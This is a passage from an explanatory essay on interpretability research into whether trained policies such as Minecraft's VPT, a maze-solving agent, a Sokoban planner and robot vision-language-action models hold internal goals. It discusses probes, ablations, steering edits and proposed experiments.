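Evidence of a goal inside a network has to meet three requirements. First, researchers must identify a pattern in the network's activity that represents an outcome. For the VPT policy, the outcome might be having logs, as opposed to an action such as holding down the attack button. Second, editing the pattern to represent a different outcome must redirect the policy toward that outcome. Third, the edit must work in many situations, including ones where reaching the outcome takes different actions. If an edit produces the same keypresses everywhere, the pattern probably represents an action.

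The usual tool for finding such a state is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a network's activity. If $e$ is the list of numbers recorded at one layer, the probe gives each possible label $k$ a score

$$w_k \cdot e$$

and picks the label with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights $w_k$ on examples for which they already know the right label.

A probe that seems to detect a goal can be detecting something else. For example, a probe trained to predict whether a Minecraft player is about to collect wood could score well by detecting trees, because players mostly collect wood when a tree is in front of them. A sensible check is to train another probe on the raw frames and see whether the network's activity gives much better predictions. Even if it does, the information may not affect the network's behavior, and only editing the activity can test that. Any large change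 to the activity will alter behavior somehow, so edits need to be compared with random changes of the same size.

### What researchers have found in VPT

Jucys and colleagues looked inside the reward-trained version of VPT. Its transformer, the part of the network that combines information over time, has 64 attention heads. Each head spreads its attention over at most 128 frames held in memory, or 6.4 seconds of play. A successful run to the diamond pickaxe takes 3 to 10 minutes, so the policy's memory never covers more than about 4 percent of it. The researchers compare the agent to Clive Wearing, a musician whose amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory but who could still play long piano pieces.

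The heads attend mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier key frames, such as those showing a dirt or cobblestone block breaking or the message that appears after the player makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suspect that key frames help the agent recognize which part of the task it has reached, though they call this speculative. Some patterns don't depend on what is happening in the game. One head attended to every fourth frame even when the researchers showed the network the same picture 1,000 times.

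Another head comes closer to representing a subgoal. Its output changes to a distinct pattern when the agent has finished one subtask and needs a crafting table for the next. The pattern lasts until the agent has selected the table, jumped, placed it underneath itself and opened it. It recurs at several points in an episode. The pattern might represent the subgoal of opening the crafting menu, or it might only accompany that sequence of keypresses. Researchers could test this by inducing the pattern when a table is already nearby. If the pattern represents the subgoal, the agent should walk over and use that table instead of placing a new one.

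When the researchers reset the memory at every step, the agent could barely run to a tree, chopped a single log with great difficulty, and never crafted anything. This shows that the policy depends on its recent past, but it reveals little about the agent's goals, because the agent could hardly act. In a milder test, the researchers replaced 128 frames with solid red while the agent stood at a tree. Once the picture returned, the agent's probability of attacking recovered to nearly 100 percent within a few frames, but its choice of where to turn the camera took much longer.

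#### Switching off parts of the network

Jucys and colleagues also tried ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what its behavior depends on. They recorded 15 seconds of play that included an attack on a villager, then replayed the frames and set each of the heads' 8,192 output numbers to zero, one at a time, for every frame. Zeroing a number noticeably changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack, and made no difference when the probability was near 0 or 100 percent.

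Some of this is arithmetic. A network computes a score for attacking, and a formula turns the score into a probability $p$. If an ablation moves the score by a small amount $\delta$, then

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta \log p \approx (1-p)\,\delta$$

At $p = 0.5$, the probability changes by $0.25\,\delta$. At $p = 0.9999$, it changes by about $0.0001\,\delta$, so the same internal disturbance has 2,500 times less effect. Jucys and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation, because they saw almost the same result in log probabilities. But by the formula on the right, log probabilities also barely move when $p$ is close to 1. Measuring changes in the odds, $p/(1-p)$, would show whether the confident decisions are more robust.

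In 2023, according to a summary by Jucys and colleagues, Joseph and others replaced each attention head's output with its average. Replacing the output of one head in the first attention layer significantly affected the score for attacking, but the agent still completed as much of its task. Jucys and colleagues later found that the most influential outputs in that layer came from the same head.

None of this is evidence that the network lacks a goal. Removing one number or one head at a time cannot reveal a state spread over many of them, since the rest would make up for the missing part. Jucys and colleagues acknowledge that they ablated only single outputs and suggest studying the connections between heads.

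#### Adding a tree

The researchers came closer to the editing test by recording the network's activity when the agent stood in front of a tree and when it stood in an empty field. They took the difference and added three times that amount to the network's activity while the agent played. Anthropic's persona vectors use the same kind of subtraction. The edited agent kept punching the air when there were no trees. When the researchers subtracted the difference instead, the agent did not punch a tree in front of it. The edited agent also lost some of its earlier abilities.

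If the edit had made the agent want wood more, the agent should have gone looking for a tree. It punched the air instead, which suggests that the edit changed either the action itself or the network's representation of what was in front of the agent. All three hypotheses allow for this, because a policy that wants wood, one that predicts what players would do, and one that has only learned cues would all start punching if the network responded as if a tree were there.

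#### Other copies of the network

Jucys and colleagues compare studying a single agent to running a behavioral biology lab with one rat. *MultiSTEVE-1s* describes 140 more agents, all fine-tuned from VPT with the STEVE-1 method and the same settings. Several of the known attention heads kept their roles in these versions, but how strongly they attended to the same meaningful frame varied substantially. Some training runs differed only by the smallest possible change to a single starting weight, yet the resulting agents behaved nearly as differently from one another as agents with entirely different starting weights and data order. The agents were similarly capable at familiar tasks, but in one setting one agent killed villagers less than 5 percent of the time and another nearly 50 percent. Knowing what a head does is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will do in an unfamiliar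 scene, and a goal found in one version might be missing from another.

### What a six-second memory implies

Jucys and colleagues conclude that VPT has probably learned to play Minecraft in "a different way than humans". This is plausible, but a policy that plays differently can still have a humanlike goal. Under the definition used here, a policy has the goal of getting wood if it steers toward wood, even if it remembers only the last six seconds. A goal stored in the weights doesn't need to be remembered, so a policy with such a goal could resume gathering wood after any interruption.

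A policy with a short memory cannot hold on to an aim formed during the game, such as going back to an unfinished bridge, unless something on the screen records it.

This has a consequence for the predictor hypothesis. A predictor with unlimited memory would weigh the player's possible aims $g$ by everything that has happened since the start. VPT has to rely on

$$P(g \mid o_{t-127}, \dots, o_t)$$

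which means that evidence about the player disappears after 6.4 seconds. The policy must then infer the aim again from what is on the screen and the last few seconds of play.

The earlier example of the fork shows the effect, with 70 percent gatherers, who turn left with probability 0.9, and 30 percent explorers, who do so with probability 0.2. Suppose that players come to three such forks, more than 6.4 seconds apart, and that nothing on the screen shows which way they turned before. The share who turn left all three times is

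$$0.7 \times 0.9^3 + 0.3 \times 0.2^3 \approx 0.51$$

A clone that remembers its earlier turns would match this. A clone with a short memory turns left at each fork with probability 0.69, regardless of its earlier turns, so it takes all three left turns with probability $0.69^3$, or about 0.33. It turns left exactly as often as the players do at each fork but is less consistent than they are over the whole route.

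In the real game, the screen preserves a lot of the past. A stone pickaxe in the row of items at the bottom, with no iron one beside it, suggests that the player is looking for iron ore. Jucys and colleagues think the agent probably also draws on its memory of past frames, because it copes well when items are in other slots, even ones that are visible only when the inventory is open. That memory extends slightly beyond 128 frames. When they inserted a single picture of the inventory into an episode, it still affected the action probabilities after that limit, but only by about 0.1 percent.

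A similar failure occurs in robots. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which a robot has to move one of several similar objects. Once the object it has placed is out of view, a policy without memory has no record of having moved it and tries to pick up a similar one. An onlooker might think that the robot wants to move all the objects, although the policy is only responding to a scene that looks like the start of the task.

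An experimenter could test VPT by swapping the contents of its inventory halfway through a game. A human player would be surprised but would remember what she was doing. A predictor with a short memory should switch to whatever aim the new items suggest, while a policy with a goal in its weights should keep pursuing that goal with the new items.

### Goals and plans that researchers have edited

Editing has worked better in smaller networks that learned from reward instead of human video, and were therefore more likely to develop internal states that represent outcomes.

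#### The maze solver

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict which way the agent would go 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the walking distance. The agent seems drawn to cheese that looks close, even if the path is long.

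A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers mark the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers recorded in other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40 percent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

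They then chose a place and set the number for it in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers in the layer, to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and headed there, though less reliably the further the place was from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped only slightly, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

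This result comes close to the standard. The state stands for a place to reach, editing it redirects the agent, and the edit works in many mazes, though not for every location. But the researchers edited only the network's representation of the cheese's location. Whatever makes the agent go to that location is in the rest of the network, which they left unchanged. Similarly, moving the pin on a driver's map changes where he drives but not his aim of reaching the pin.

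The same problem affects their attempt to weaken the agent's pursuit of cheese. When they subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. Further tests showed that this was often equivalent to the network not seeing the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect on cheese-seeking, although one might expect a stronger desire for cheese to increase it.

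#### The Sokoban planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one wrong push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward and had no built-in model of how the game works. They probed the network for concepts useful in planning, examined how its plan formed, and then edited the plan.

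The network keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square of the 8-by-8 board. Probes that read only those numbers could predict whether the agent would step onto a square again and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Making the agent stand still for five steps before moving made the routes more accurate. Sometimes the network first formed an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one.

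For the edits, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for a direction at the start of the long one:

$$e'_{x,y} = e_{x,y} + w_k$$

The table shows, for each of the network's three layers, how often the agent solved the level by the long route after that layer was edited. The control is a random change of about the same size.

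| Edited route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level, so successful edits changed the agent's route but not what it achieved. The network clearly uses predictions about the future to choose its actions, which a list of cues or a habit of copying would not do. This is strong evidence that the network steers toward an outcome. But the researchers found the plan, not a separate state that represents wanting boxes on targets. Such a state may not exist, since the agent had the same objective in every level and that objective could be built into its weights.

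### Intent in networks that learned by imitation

A cloned network might represent what the people or agents it imitates are trying to do. The clearest demonstration is Google's *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf et al., 2025), which trained networks to predict the actions of software agents that had to visit colored locations in a certain order. One set of agents moved on a grid, and another controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards and did not show which location an agent was heading for. The loss was the same kind as VPT's, with an added term for predicting the next observation.

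On the grid, linear probes could decode the agent's current subgoal from the network's activity, and they assigned the correct subgoal a higher probability the longer the agent had been moving toward it. The network had learned to infer where an agent was going from its previous steps, although it was trained only to predict the next action.

Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and trained a small edit for each subgoal, which changes the activity $e$ in a middle layer to

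$$e + U^{(g)} e$$

where $U^{(g)}$ is a table of numbers for subgoal $g$. They switched the edits on one after another, choosing by hand which subgoal came next. The network then completed a large share of new tasks that had more subgoals than any in its training, in orders it had not seen. The edits worked best in the middle of the network, although the probes worked from there to the last layer.

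This meets the three requirements better than anything found in VPT, and the network learned by imitation. But the demonstrators were programs in very simple worlds, and the researchers trained the edits on labeled examples of better play than the network had seen before, so some of the skill may come from the edits. The network also learned to represent the aims of whichever agent it was predicting, which doesn't show that it has goals of its own.

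#### Robot policies

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes probes of one such model, OpenVLA, that test for facts about the scene, such as whether a bowl is on a plate, and for a subgoal, the object the robot should move toward. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls the results of such probes promising but notes that they cover only the present state. It proposes testing whether a model's activity also predicts how a physical quantity will change if the robot makes a particular movement. This would be more relevant to goals, since steering toward an outcome involves responding to the effects an action would have.

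Instructions make a robot's intent easier to find in its activity, but harder to interpret. If someone tells a robot to pick up the milk, a probe that detects "milk" may only be detecting the instruction, which the robot may not follow. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies in simulated scenes with several objects within reach, and changed the instruction to name a different object from the one the policy had learned to fetch in that scene. The robot went for the old object 86.5 to 98.3 percent of the time and for the newly named one 0.5 to 13 percent of the time. Two of the policies behaved much the same way on a physical robot.

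Probes could nevertheless read the new target from the policies' activity with high accuracy. The policies did use language, since replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence reduced success in every set of tasks, in one of them from at least 97 percent to 12 percent or less. Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction contributed little to the choice of action compared with the images, and that attention could stay on the old object after the instruction changed. In many robot datasets, each scene comes with a single task, so a policy can do well in training without learning to choose between objects.

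The newer studies disagree about how much a successful probe reveals about behavior. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) examines robot models that also learn to predict future images. It reports that the robot succeeds more often on instructions whose targets a probe can read more accurately, but notes that this does not establish causality. A model can also represent intent because its developers trained it to. In *Act with Intent* (2026), a separate AI model wrote one sentence about what each stretch of a demonstration accomplished, and the robot model trained on those sentences. Finding that intent in the robot model later would mainly show that the training had worked.

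Editing experiments on robots can also confuse a change in which object the model selects with a change in where it locates that object. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes swapping parts of a model's activity between two versions of a scene. If the swap affects the activity for the object's name, the robot reaches for the other object because the model has selected it. If the swap affects the activity for the image, the robot may reach for that same place because the model has mislocated the original object. The robot's movement looks the same in both cases. The confusion arises when the two versions differ in both the requested object and the objects' positions, so the remedy is to add comparisons that change only one of these. One comparison keeps the scene fixed and names the other object in the instruction, and another keeps the requested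 object the same but moves it.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a more direct test. It injects activity recorded during task A into a robot performing task B, then measures whether the robot's movements are more like those of A or B. For X-VLA, the difference was too small to tell which task they resembled more in 60 percent of steps, compared with 0.3 percent for another model. Such an edit can show which goal controls the robot only when the two goals require different movements.

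### Whose aim is it?

If the predictor hypothesis is true, researchers should be able to find human intent in a network, because a predictor estimates $P(g \mid h)$, the probability of each aim given the frames so far. A probe that reads the player's aim from the VPT policy's activity would be reading this estimate, as in the networks of Kobayashi and colleagues. Editing the estimate should also redirect the policy across many situations, because all its later actions depend on it. A predictor could therefore meet all three requirements for a goal even if the goal is the player's and not its own.

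An internalized goal might be harder to find with probes. Probes work by comparing cases in which something is present with cases in which it is absent, but a goal fixed in the weights is always present. A probe could detect where the nearest tree is or how many logs the policy still needs, but a probe for wanting wood would have no training examples in which the policy doesn't want it. If anything, an aim that a probe can easily read, and that changes with the footage, supports the predictor hypothesis.

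The two hypotheses make different predictions about what the policy will do after an edit to its activity stops. To test them, an experimenter could record contractors who have been told either to gather wood or to explore, run the pretrained VPT policy's network on their frames, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart from the network's activity. She would then start the policy with footage of a gatherer and let it play in a place where piles of logs are always in sight. For ten seconds, she would push its activity from "gatherer" to "explorer", and then stop. By then, the policy's memory would contain only the edited play.

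| Hypothesis | During the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | It explores | It mostly keeps exploring |
| Internalized goal of getting wood | It goes to the logs, unless the edit happened to change its own goal | It goes to the logs |
| Cue-response | Its actions change, but not toward any particular outcome | It responds to whatever is on the screen |

A predictor should keep exploring because its own recent behavior is now evidence about the player. With the numbers from the fork, a single right turn raises the probability that the player is an explorer from 30 to 77 percent, and ten seconds of exploring would presumably raise it more. A policy with an internalized goal has no reason to continue, because its weights haven't changed and the logs are still there.

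A policy that repeats its last actions would also carry on after the edit ends. To test for this, the experimenter should put a wall across the policy's path just as the edit stops. A policy that predicts explorers should go around it, while one that repeats its own actions should walk into it. She should also run the experiment with random edits of the same size, and with frames from a real explorer in place of the edit. If the policy is a predictor, the real frames alone should move the probe's reading toward "explorer" and change the policy's behavior in much the same way as the edit.

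The edit might change what the network detects on the screen, as in the maze. To check this, the experimenter could swap the positions of the logs and a cave entrance during some runs. If the edit changed the policy's aim to exploring, the policy should go to the cave wherever it is. If the edit changed a location instead, the policy should go to where the cave used to be.
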